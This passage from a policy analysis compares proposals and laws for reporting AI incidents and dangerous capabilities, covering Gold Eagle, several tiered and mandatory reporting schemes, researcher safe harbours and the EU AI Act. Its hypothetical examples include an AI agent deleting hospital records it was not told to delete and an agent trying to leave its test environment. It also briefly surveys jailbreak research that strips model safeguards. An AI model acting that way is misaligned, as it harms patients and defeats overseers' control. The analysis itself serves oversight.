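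In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked ways to improve AI security. They placed better sharing of information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Progress on the centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the centre right so that industry would not feel it needed a parallel group later.

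Others were already working on alternatives. The information technology industry's centre had responded to the Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In October 2025, according to a press release on EIN Presswire, a private association at the Kennedy Space Center launched a body also called the AI-ISAC, which is separate from the government's plan. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

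Meanwhile, Trump's June 2026 order called for a narrower arrangement, a clearing house for software flaws, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2026). The White House announced the arrangement in July and said that it included developers of open-source models (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

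The clearing house, called Gold Eagle, checks flaws that AI systems have found, removes duplicates and passes them on for repair. It uses a disclosure platform run by the same Carnegie Mellon institute that opened CERT in 1988, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. CISA helps manage Gold Eagle, but the White House has left the agency out of public discussion of its new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

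The hospital agent's testers could report the flaw in the practice server to Gold Eagle, and the server's maker might release a fix sooner. Gold Eagle does not take incident reports, which still go through the existing channels. It is also designed for flaws in particular pieces of software, so it has no obvious place for the more general warning that the agent can find such flaws by itself.

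## Proposals for a legal duty on AI developers, 2024 to 2025

Several proposals from 2024 and 2025 covered the kind of warning that Gold Eagle leaves out. Some would have required developers by law to report, while others relied partly or wholly on voluntary reporting.

### Who would report what

Kolt and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google DeepMind, designed a scheme with two tiers, one for governments alone and one that also includes other developers and independent experts. In cybersecurity, for example, a developer would tell only the government where its data centres are, but would tell everyone in the scheme if a model could find software flaws, write malicious programs or copy itself.

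This tiered scheme could be voluntary or mandatory. In the voluntary version, reciprocity and the refundable deposit would encourage developers to take part. A law could instead punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. Reports could be due a set number of days before release, or when a model reaches some level of capability, which is harder to define. Recipients would decide how to respond. Officials might ask for more tests, and rival developers might revise their safety plans.

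*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, focuses on findings about what models can do and favors mandatory reporting. Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to report any ability that seriously threatens security or public safety, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. Outside testers, academics and whistleblowers could report too. A government clearing house would forward serious reports to a working group for that type of danger, with the health department leading on biological weapons and CISA on hacking. The group would check the finding and plan a response. If many lives were at risk, the president and the National Security Council would take over.

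The plan leaves the deadline to lawmakers but cites CIRCIA's 72 hours as a precedent. If Congress did not act, the clearing house would rely on voluntary reports. It could sign agreements with developers that limit what agencies may do with the information.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, proposes a larger role for ordinary users. It was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies would have to report certain incidents promptly and could report others voluntarily, while members of the public could report harm directly. A patient whose operation the hospital postponed after the agent deleted its records could file a report even if neither the hospital nor the developer did. An independent body would receive the reports, and a new agency would investigate the most significant incidents and recommend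 safety rules. Dixon and Frase also suggest building an equivalent of a flight recorder into AI systems.

The government would set minimum standards for every agency that collects reports. Hospital reporting in the United States shows the problem with differing standards. More than half the states require hospitals to report serious errors and started from the same list of events, but many have altered the list, which makes national totals hard to compile. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) later set out what a mandatory report should contain. The original design does not define which incidents companies would have to report, though that definition would largely determine the burden on them.

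Ortega (2025) proposes the strictest duty in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would have to write a *national security case*, which uses test results to argue in a structured way that the model does not endanger national security. After release, any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

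In Ortega's example, an attacker uses a model to write convincing fake messages to employees of an electricity grid operator. The model's developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent this. Six hours after discovering the attack, the developer phones the agency, which warns the operator. About three weeks after the call, the agency investigates, with access to the attacker's exchanges with the model, and finds a new way around the safeguards. It then orders all relevant developers to test their models against this method. Under the other designs, the recipients of a report could mostly only recommend such tests.

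Two further proposals would not oblige developers to report anything. In Britain, *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommended that the technology department start with the government's own AI systems. Departments would report failures of these systems, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. The technology department would also ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team to investigate and respond to incidents. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a national hub for voluntary reports of harms and of hazards likely to cause harm. Its *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) also supported two bills in Congress. One would have set up a public database of AI incidents, and the other would have commissioned a report on how to set one up.

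Strauss and colleagues (2025) looked to the SEC, which already requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. These disclosures are public, and the SEC is an experienced regulator. But companies only have to report incidents that matter to investors. If the hospital agent did $20 million of damage, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could cover it with a thousandth of that revenue, so its investors might not care even though the patients would. The SEC's cyber rule also excludes unlisted companies.

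### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim classify reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the danger has come to causing harm, whether the law requires reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The four most detailed proposals are compared below on every dimension except anonymity.

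| | Tiered scheme | Coordinated disclosure | Hybrid design | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Early warning | Learning and accountability | Containing threats and correcting safeguards |
| Sender and recipient | Developers to government, other participants and experts | Developers, testers and whistleblowers to a government clearing house | Companies and the public to an independent body | Developers to one government agency |
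| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights, including discrimination | Threats to national security |
| Stage of danger | Anything from a capability finding to actual harm | Capability findings | Mainly incidents | Near misses and harm after release |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory, with a voluntary fallback | Mandatory for some incidents, voluntary for others | Mandatory |
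| Action afterwards | Recipients decide | Agencies check the finding and prepare defences | Investigation and recommendations | Emergency response, investigation and binding orders |

Anonymity matters most to individuals, who often stay silent because they fear retaliation. *Coordinated Disclosure* therefore calls for legal protection of whistleblowers. Kolt and colleagues would remove a developer's name from some reports shared with its competitors, but not from reports to government. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports can be impossible to follow up.

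Learning and accountability can conflict, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to disclose its mistakes. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both. In the nine industries, mandatory reports usually go to regulators, but voluntary reports can go to a body that cannot punish anyone. In aviation, pilots and other staff send accounts of unsafe situations to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to penalise them. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

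The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A recipient without enforcement powers may therefore help, but companies also need to see some benefit.

This is a problem for Ortega's design, in which the agency that takes the emergency call can later order changes. A developer might hesitate to call about a doubtful case if doing so could start an investigation. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests four possible hosts for its clearing house, including CISA and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body at the time. It notes that companies might worry less about reporting to the institute, which was not part of a regulator. Regulators can also have a motive to avoid reports if a long list of accidents would make them look bad.

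The main lesson from the nine industries about thresholds is that they should be specific. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects concerned safety. One of them later recalled its vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim also suggest staged reports like those under NIS2.

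Reporting schemes for near misses are usually voluntary, but nuclear power is an exception, and Ortega uses it as a model. In 2024 an American plant had to notify its regulator because a containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although no accident was under way. The nuclear rules can require this because they list the safety systems whose failure a plant must report. AI has no comparable list, so Ortega's national security case is meant to make each developer write one in advance.

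CSET offers some evidence that mandates produce more reports. From 1998 to 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals. A national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The ratio of about 63 to one probably overstates the mandate's effect, because the voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, and New York's "adverse events" may be a broader category.

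Another example is a 2021 order that made carmakers report crashes involving automated driving. The American road safety regulator recorded 522 crashes in less than two years, after investigating only 42 in the previous five years. The order probably made a difference, although the first figure counts reports, the second counts investigations, and the number of such cars was growing.

It is harder to tell whether the New York reports made patients safer. The state studied cases in which surgeons had operated on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and introduced new procedures in 2001. Such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, chance could easily produce a fall of eight. CSET gives no figure from before the new procedures, which would be the natural comparison.

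A public hotline alone may miss many users' complaints. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The patient in the hybrid design would probably complain to the hospital first, so the public channel would work better if hospitals and AI companies had to pass serious complaints on to it.

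### A model that finds flaws as well as an expert

Suppose the hospital agent's developer learns two months before release that the agent can find serious software flaws as well as an expert can. No outsider has used it yet, and nothing has gone wrong.

*Coordinated Disclosure* describes a similar scenario. The developer tells the clearing house, perhaps within 72 hours if Congress copies CIRCIA, and the clearing house passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer protects the model against theft and restricts what users can do with it. Over the following months, the developer and federal agencies use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure so that someone can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

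This ending is optimistic because it depends on CISA having people who can test the model, software makers writing the repairs, and hospitals installing them. The report itself would not delay the release, since the plan lists a pause as a possible response but does not require one.

In the tiered scheme, participating developers receive the evidence at the same time as the government and the experts, or soon after, and can then test their own models for the same ability. Under coordinated disclosure, they depend on the clearing house to tell them. The timing rule could greatly affect how soon a developer has to report a finding. If reports were due 30 days before release, the developer could keep the finding to itself for the first month. If the duty began when the model reached a certain capability level, the developer would have to report it at once. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that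 developers could show evidence of dangerous abilities to only some parts of government.

Under Ortega's regime, the developer has no incident to report, because the duty covers only models already released to the public. It must still write its national security case before release. It cannot honestly argue that the agent lacks the ability, so it has to argue that its safeguards will keep criminals from using it. Ortega suggests that the agency might review such cases in advance, but does not make this a firm part of the design. Without a review, officials might first hear of the ability after a criminal had got past the safeguards. They might never hear of it if the company only used the agent internally.

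| | Coordinated disclosure | Tiered scheme | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outsiders to learn | The clearing house, then CISA | Government, participating developers and experts | The government agency |
| When | Before release, by a deadline that Congress would set | Probably before release, but the timing is undecided | Within 24 hours of discovering an incident after release, unless the agency reviews the security case earlier |
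| Who must act | The developer must report, and CISA leads the response | The developer must report, if the scheme is mandatory | The developer must report and obey orders to improve its safeguards |

The hybrid design is difficult to apply here because it does not define the incidents that companies must report. Hospitals would have no right to a warning under any of the designs and would depend on an agency to pass one on.

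Ortega's agency has the strongest powers but may be the last to learn of the danger. A law could combine an early report to a clearing house with the power to order changes. But developers would then have even more reason to avoid testing, because a capability finding could delay a release.

### Reports as evidence in court

A candid report can help people who sue the developer. If it says that an AI agent deleted files in pre-release testing, patients whose records the agent later deletes can use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. Wei and Heim found that fear of liability is among the most common reasons for not reporting. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would leave them with less to report.

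Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours similar to those in environmental and financial regulation. *Coordinated Disclosure* recommends broader protection, which would shield companies that share test results from regulatory liability and reputational damage. It also points out that testing can create legal risks. For example, someone who asks a model for secret information about nuclear weapons to see whether it will answer may commit a crime by receiving the answer.

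Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages reports. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. But physicians may not act as they said they would, and a large company with its own lawyers may behave differently from a doctor.

Victims may pay for the protection. Suppose a patient has lost $100,000 and would have a 60% chance of winning in court with the developer's report, but only 20% without it. Suppose also that developers without a safe harbour write a candid report after one incident in four. The patient's average chance of winning is then

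0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

A safe harbour that keeps every report out of court lowers this to 20%, which costs the patient $10,000 on average. If developers then report every incident candidly, there are three extra reports for every four incidents. Each extra report would have to prevent about $13,000 of harm to make up for the victims' losses. That seems achievable if hundreds of hospitals use the same agent. But it would protect future patients by reducing compensation for people already harmed. The calculation also leaves out the chance that developers will take less care once they expect to pay less in damages.

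Victims lose less if the safe harbour covers only the report, as in CISA's proposal for CIRCIA. Patients could not show the report to a jury, but they could still demand the agent's logs and question the testers. This would help them only if the law also required the developer to keep the logs. Protecting the company from any lawsuit over the incident would be much harder to justify, because it could leave patients with no compensation.

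### Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

The proposals differ on how much information the government should receive. Kolt and colleagues would give it details of a model's design, training data and training methods, so that officials can anticipate new risks. *Coordinated Disclosure* would leave all of these out of its reports because competitors or spies might try to steal them. Its reports would identify the model and describe the tests, their results, the computing power used and the planned safeguards. It also recommends exempting trade secrets from public records requests.

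The shorter report is probably enough for a warning about hacking. CISA can help hospitals prepare without knowing how the developer trained the agent. Officials who want to predict what next year's models can do might need the longer report, but they could collect that information separately, from fewer companies and under tighter security.

Even a short report could help an attacker who obtained it. According to *Coordinated Disclosure*, defenders have time to prepare only if attackers do not know about the reported ability or cannot get a model that has it. Once a developer has published such a model for anyone to download and attackers have noticed the ability, keeping the report secret protects very little.

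Tiered access limits how many people could leak a report, but also how many can use it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, sharing it with three government offices carries about a 3% risk of a leak, and adding ten developers and ten groups of experts raises the risk to about 21%. The developers could receive the test without the specific flaws the agent found and still use it to check their own models.

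Sharing capability findings with rivals may also breach antitrust law. In 2014, US authorities assured companies that exchanging information about cyber threats would not normally do so. *Coordinated Disclosure* argues that this assurance probably does not cover capability findings, because a model's capabilities are often commercially sensitive. It suggests that the authorities clarify the law and perhaps create a limited safe harbour for exchanges about safety.

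### Low-value paperwork

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, argues that broad duties produce low-value paperwork. His concern applies most clearly to the hybrid design, which aims to record harm from AI in every industry and does not define the threshold for mandatory reports. *Coordinated Disclosure*, which supports mandatory reports, also warns that a centre responsible for all "AI risks" could receive an enormous number of reports. It cites an American hotline for child abuse images that has struggled with the volume it receives.

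The proposed clearing house would be small, with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million. It would receive an estimated 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies. Even 1,000 reports would be only about 67 per employee, compared with roughly 375 under CISA's plans for CIRCIA. The estimate dates from 2024 and assumes that each company tests its models about four times a year. More developers or more frequent tests would increase the number of reports.

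A narrow threshold can miss dangers that grow slowly. Several experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure* warned that small improvements in a model's abilities add up. If developers had to report only a rise of 20 percentage points or more in an agent's success rate at breaking into servers, an agent that improved by 10 points with each of four updates would never trigger the duty, despite a total rise of 40 points. A threshold at a fixed level, such as a 30% success rate, would avoid this problem.

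Ortega's threshold looks narrow because it concerns only threats to national security, but taken literally it could cover a great deal. In terms of probability, an event *E* weakens a claim *C* whenever

*P*(*C* | *E*) < *P*(*C*)

An event is an incident if it makes the claim less likely to be true, even slightly. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the agent cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network. It then receives an unconfirmed complaint that would be twice as likely if the claim were false. Its confidence falls to about 90%, so the complaint is an incident. A confirmed break-in by an amateur would also be an incident, and would reduce its confidence almost to zero. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to future research. A workable rule would need to separate these two cases, probably with examples, because few companies can state their confidence so precisely.

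Developers could also avoid reports by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency check that every case includes certain broad claims, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A kind of attack the developer had never considered would then still require a report. But the broader the claims, the more events could weaken them, so this remedy makes the problem of trivial reports worse.

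Wei and Heim support voluntary channels alongside mandatory ones, as does CSET. Dixon and Frase add that a voluntary option may reduce opposition to the mandate. A narrow duty with voluntary reports for everything else would address much of Thierer's objection, but the railway example shows how few companies may volunteer. A narrow duty would also let companies choose whether to report the near misses they have most reason to hide.

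A law could require companies to report a few specific kinds of near miss, as the nuclear rules do. It might require a report whenever an AI agent tries to leave its test environment, or whenever someone has to stop it from deleting data it wasn't told to delete. Companies would find these rules easier to follow than a general duty to report dangerous events, but a regulator would have to add to the list as new kinds of failure appeared.

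## Duties for academics and regulators

The proposals of 2024 and 2025 put the duty to report mainly on developers, who can report only what they know. In the hospital example, an outside researcher discovered the email trick, so the developer has nothing to report until the researcher tells someone.

Outsiders find many flaws of this kind. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists more than a dozen studies of models already in public use. Some researchers got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little online text. Others removed the safeguards through the companies' own customisation services, in ways the companies could not detect.

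Another gap is that a regulator may keep a report to itself, so a hospital could obey the law without its report helping other hospitals. Fixing this requires giving regulators a duty to share reports.

### One flaw, five developers

If the email trick works on agents from five companies, a researcher who wants to warn them all has to find five reporting channels and fill in five different forms.

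In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 such channels, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three channels let the reporter stay anonymous, and many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If the researcher warns only one company, the customers of the other four may stay exposed.

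The team's free reporting tool is also called FLARE-AI. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the later questions, only six of which are compulsory. The researcher then names the affected models and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Each chosen recipient gets the same report, in a format that computers can sort. The tool keeps no copy by default.

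*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system in which recipients subscribe to labels. For example, Meta could receive every report about its models, and a government agency every report labelled as a cybersecurity risk. Both ideas resemble a 2025 proposal in which 34 experts called for better reporting, coordination and protection of researchers, according to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*.

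Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it does not prepare reports in the form a particular regulator requires. Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely, but that risk seems worth accepting here because each of the five developers has something to repair.

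### What a law could ask of a researcher

The lightest duty would be to tell the affected developer, as many security researchers already do by custom. A duty to tell every affected developer would be harder to meet, since someone who has tested one agent cannot know which others share its flaw. The law could let researchers meet this duty by sending one report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which would look for the other affected developers.

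For findings about a model's capabilities, a duty to tell an authority would be more useful than a duty to tell the developer. If academics show that a publicly downloadable model can break into hospital servers, CISA can warn hospitals even though the developer can't recall the model. An authority can also act when a developer ignores the researcher. However, the government would hold a growing store of unrepaired flaws, with the dangers that critics of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act described.

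The heaviest duty would be to delay publication. Software researchers commonly wait 45 or 90 days before publishing a flaw, on the assumption that a fix is coming. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains why that assumption is weaker for AI. Fixing a flaw may require the developer to retrain the model at great expense, may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or may be impossible. Developers may therefore keep selling a model with a known flaw. A ban on publishing before a fix, like China's, could then prevent a researcher from ever publishing, whereas a fixed waiting period would not.

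A clear rule might even lead some researchers to publish sooner. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe people so unsure what they may release that they share their findings only with close contacts. This account comes from informal conversations among AI testers and doesn't show how common the problem is.

### The precedent in biology

American universities already have duties like these for dangerous biological research. A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could have serious consequences for society by making a germ or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. An independent panel must review any project that might have such a result before the government funds it.

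Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project falls into either group, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a federally funded project turns out to be one the policy may ban, the scientist must stop work immediately and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the university can lose their current federal funding, and up to five years of new federal life sciences funding, for failing to recognise and report the danger. Universities must also submit a yearly report on risky projects funded from other sources.

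The rules on publication are much less strict. The government did not impose a general delay on publication, even for research that might start a pandemic. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that journals consider stricter reviews. An approved project's safety plan may require the scientist to warn the publisher before submitting a paper.

Universities also have an older duty to report accidents. Those with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must report significant problems in work with engineered genetic material within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed extending its rules to natural germs that cause human disease and listing the incidents universities must report, including any confirmed or possible infection caught in a laboratory. The comment period closed on 19 October.

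Much of the July policy is not yet in operation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. NIH's guidance was due by 17 November, but the agency does not appear to have published it by early December. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. About 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

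The same article reports the views of two American scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Much of the criticism concerns the ban and its vague wording more than the 24-hour notice. But the vague wording also makes the notice requirement harder to follow, because scientists who are unsure what the ban covers can't tell when they have a violation to report.

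An AI law could use the same method of enforcement, since many academics who test AI depend on federal grants. That method would not reach hobbyists or researchers at companies with no federal funding, and the biology policy only "strongly" encourages privately funded institutions to follow it. The prompt notice is more useful to copy than the order to stop work, which would achieve less in AI than in biology. A biologist can stop an experiment and lock the germ in a freezer, but someone else could still find the email trick after a researcher stopped testing the hospital agent.

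The biology policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not ban purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless certain foreign countries, institutions or individuals are involved. Its limits apply once a scientist plans to make a designed agent in a laboratory.

### Researchers who might stop looking

Academics may object that a compulsory delay lets a company or government influence when embarrassing results appear. A fixed period that neither can extend would limit this. The delay could also cover only the details an attacker needs, so a researcher could still warn immediately that, for example, AI agents in hospitals can leak passwords. This does not fully answer the objection, because other scientists need the same details to check the result, and withholding them delays criticism of the research.

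A more practical worry is that a duty to report will lead people to stop testing. Suppose 100 academics examine AI agents in their spare time, each has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and 60% of those who find one report it. That gives six reports on average. If everyone obeyed a duty to report and all 100 kept testing, the average would rise to ten. But if more than 40 of them quit to avoid the paperwork and the risk of punishment, it would fall below six. Lawmakers can address this problem among developers by requiring them to test, but they can't require volunteers to do so.

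Academics already have reasons to hesitate before reporting risks. Leading AI companies' terms of service forbid much of the research into AI risks, and companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that the rules did not allow outsiders to bypass a chatbot's safeguards even to assess threats to US national security. Under such terms, researchers required to report to the developer would have to hand over evidence that they had broken its rules.

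Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to protect researchers in two ways. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend the researcher's account for that research. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, to stop criminals from posing as researchers. Companies could instead review suspensions through an open appeals process, which would be cheaper but would interrupt the research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

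In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbour can exclude people who withhold their findings until someone pays them. But it covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. If the hospital agent runs on another company's model, that model's developer can still close the researcher's account, even if the agent's maker has promised not to sue.

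A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either. Under US Justice Department policy since 2022, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but the policy defines such research in terms of security flaws, so it is less clear whether it would cover someone testing whether an AI agent deletes records by mistake. The Copyright Office declined to exempt AI researchers from a related law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the law did not apply to their common methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that other methods may still be illegal. The experts Musser and colleagues convened in 2022 saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws at that time, but attacks on AI were then mostly laboratory exercises.

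In a few cases the evidence is illegal. A researcher who shows that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping or sending the image. Of the 12 channels in the FLARE-AI survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI directs such cases to the proper authorities and does not accept them through its normal form. A reporting law would need to exempt them from its normal reporting process in the same way.

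A reasonable law would first give good-faith testers legal protection and then require them to report only serious flaws. The protection would be useful even if no duty to report followed, and imposing the duty without it could leave the public with less information than before.

### Getting reports out of the regulator's office

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations to report cyberattacks and sets duties for the authorities that receive the reports. Each member state has at least one computer emergency team, and NIS2 links the teams in a network for exchanging information. A team that receives an early warning must give the victim initial feedback and any advice it requests, within 24 hours if possible. If a serious incident affects two or more member states, the authorities must inform the other affected countries and ENISA without undue delay. A separate network coordinates the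 response to large crises.

NIS2 also requires each country to send ENISA anonymous totals of incidents, threats and near misses every three months. Every six months, ENISA must tell the network what it has learned. These reports are too slow to stop an attack, but they could reveal a pattern that no single country had noticed.

A similar duty for AI would need a different test for warning other countries. If the hospital agent deletes records in Belgium, the harm is local, yet French hospitals that run the same agent need to know. The authority should therefore ask where people use the product as well as where the harm occurred.

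Regulators can also share information with developers. The experts Gekker and colleagues surveyed want governments to give AI companies classified intelligence about foreign states that may try to steal or sabotage the companies' models. Companies can't easily collect this intelligence themselves. Some of the paper's authors sell security services to AI companies, though independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

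### When to alert other countries

If a government warned its neighbours about every AI failure, they would soon ignore its warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria for choosing which incidents to raise with other countries. The criteria sort incidents into three categories: *escalate* if countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* if they should share information or offer help, and *discard* otherwise.

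Here is roughly how the lost hospital records would fare:

1. AI helped cause the loss, and no exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
2. Nothing calls for immediate escalation. The triggers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over its system.
3. The near miss at the first hospital had the same cause, so the two events count as one group.
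4. The harm probably falls below level 4 on a five-level scale, and containing it does not require several countries to act.
5. The near miss revealed a failure that could affect hospitals elsewhere, so the result is an alert.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, some of them with invented variations. The result was escalation for five, including a state-sponsored cyberattack, alerts for two, and discard for three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The team had also designed the criteria and had no independent list of correct answers, so the exercise can show where the rules are hard to apply but not how often they would fail. Some results also depended on judgement. Two of the escalations were based on severe harm, although neither case reached level 4 in any single category when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions.

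The exercise is more useful for exposing blind spots, which Gomez and colleagues also find in existing AI laws. One blind spot is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer can know that someone has stolen its model but may never learn what the thief does with it. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

Judging each event alone can also understate harm. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might be rated as moderate harm, even though millions together would be rated as severe. EU rules address this problem for banks by requiring them to count computer failures with the same cause together.

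Some legal thresholds are also too vague to apply. For example, developers have no measurable definition of "serious harm to a person's health". The banking rules, by contrast, set numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting over 24 hours.

The hardest problem is harm with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these signs. Weekly alerts would be useless, but the problem is too serious to ignore. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and acting when it changes sharply, though companies would first have to agree on what to count. If the rate rose to 0.1% with the same number of users, about 200,000 more people would show these signs,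 and regulators could investigate why.

### Reporting arrangements in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries, published in November 2026, suggests that few governments are ready to exchange such alerts. Its researchers used public information up to 31 August to assess each country on 22 indicators in six areas, including law, technical testing and international cooperation. Countries had made the most progress in setting up institutions, but were weaker at testing AI systems, checking that companies comply and holding them accountable.

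At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response, learning from past incidents and warning other countries also lagged. Rich countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries scored about the same as poorer ones but had different weaknesses.

The researchers chose the countries for their own purposes and say the results are not a ranking, so the 30% figure does not describe the world as a whole. It also combines incident reporting with the sharing of near misses, and a country could be good at one and poor at the other. Because the assessment relied on public information, it could miss a confidential channel that works well or credit a published procedure that nobody uses.

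## The first AI reporting laws, 2024 to 2026

The European Union, California, New York and China are among the few places that require AI companies to report some dangers. China issued its rules on generative AI in 2023, the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in 2026. Each law defines a reportable event differently, but the European and American ones usually require a report only after somebody has been harmed.

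### Two reporting duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates finished AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Both sets of rules require reports of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
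- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. The supplier must tell a national authority once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, the supplier has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

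National authorities must then notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted on the incident, according to the version published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the older rules on devices.

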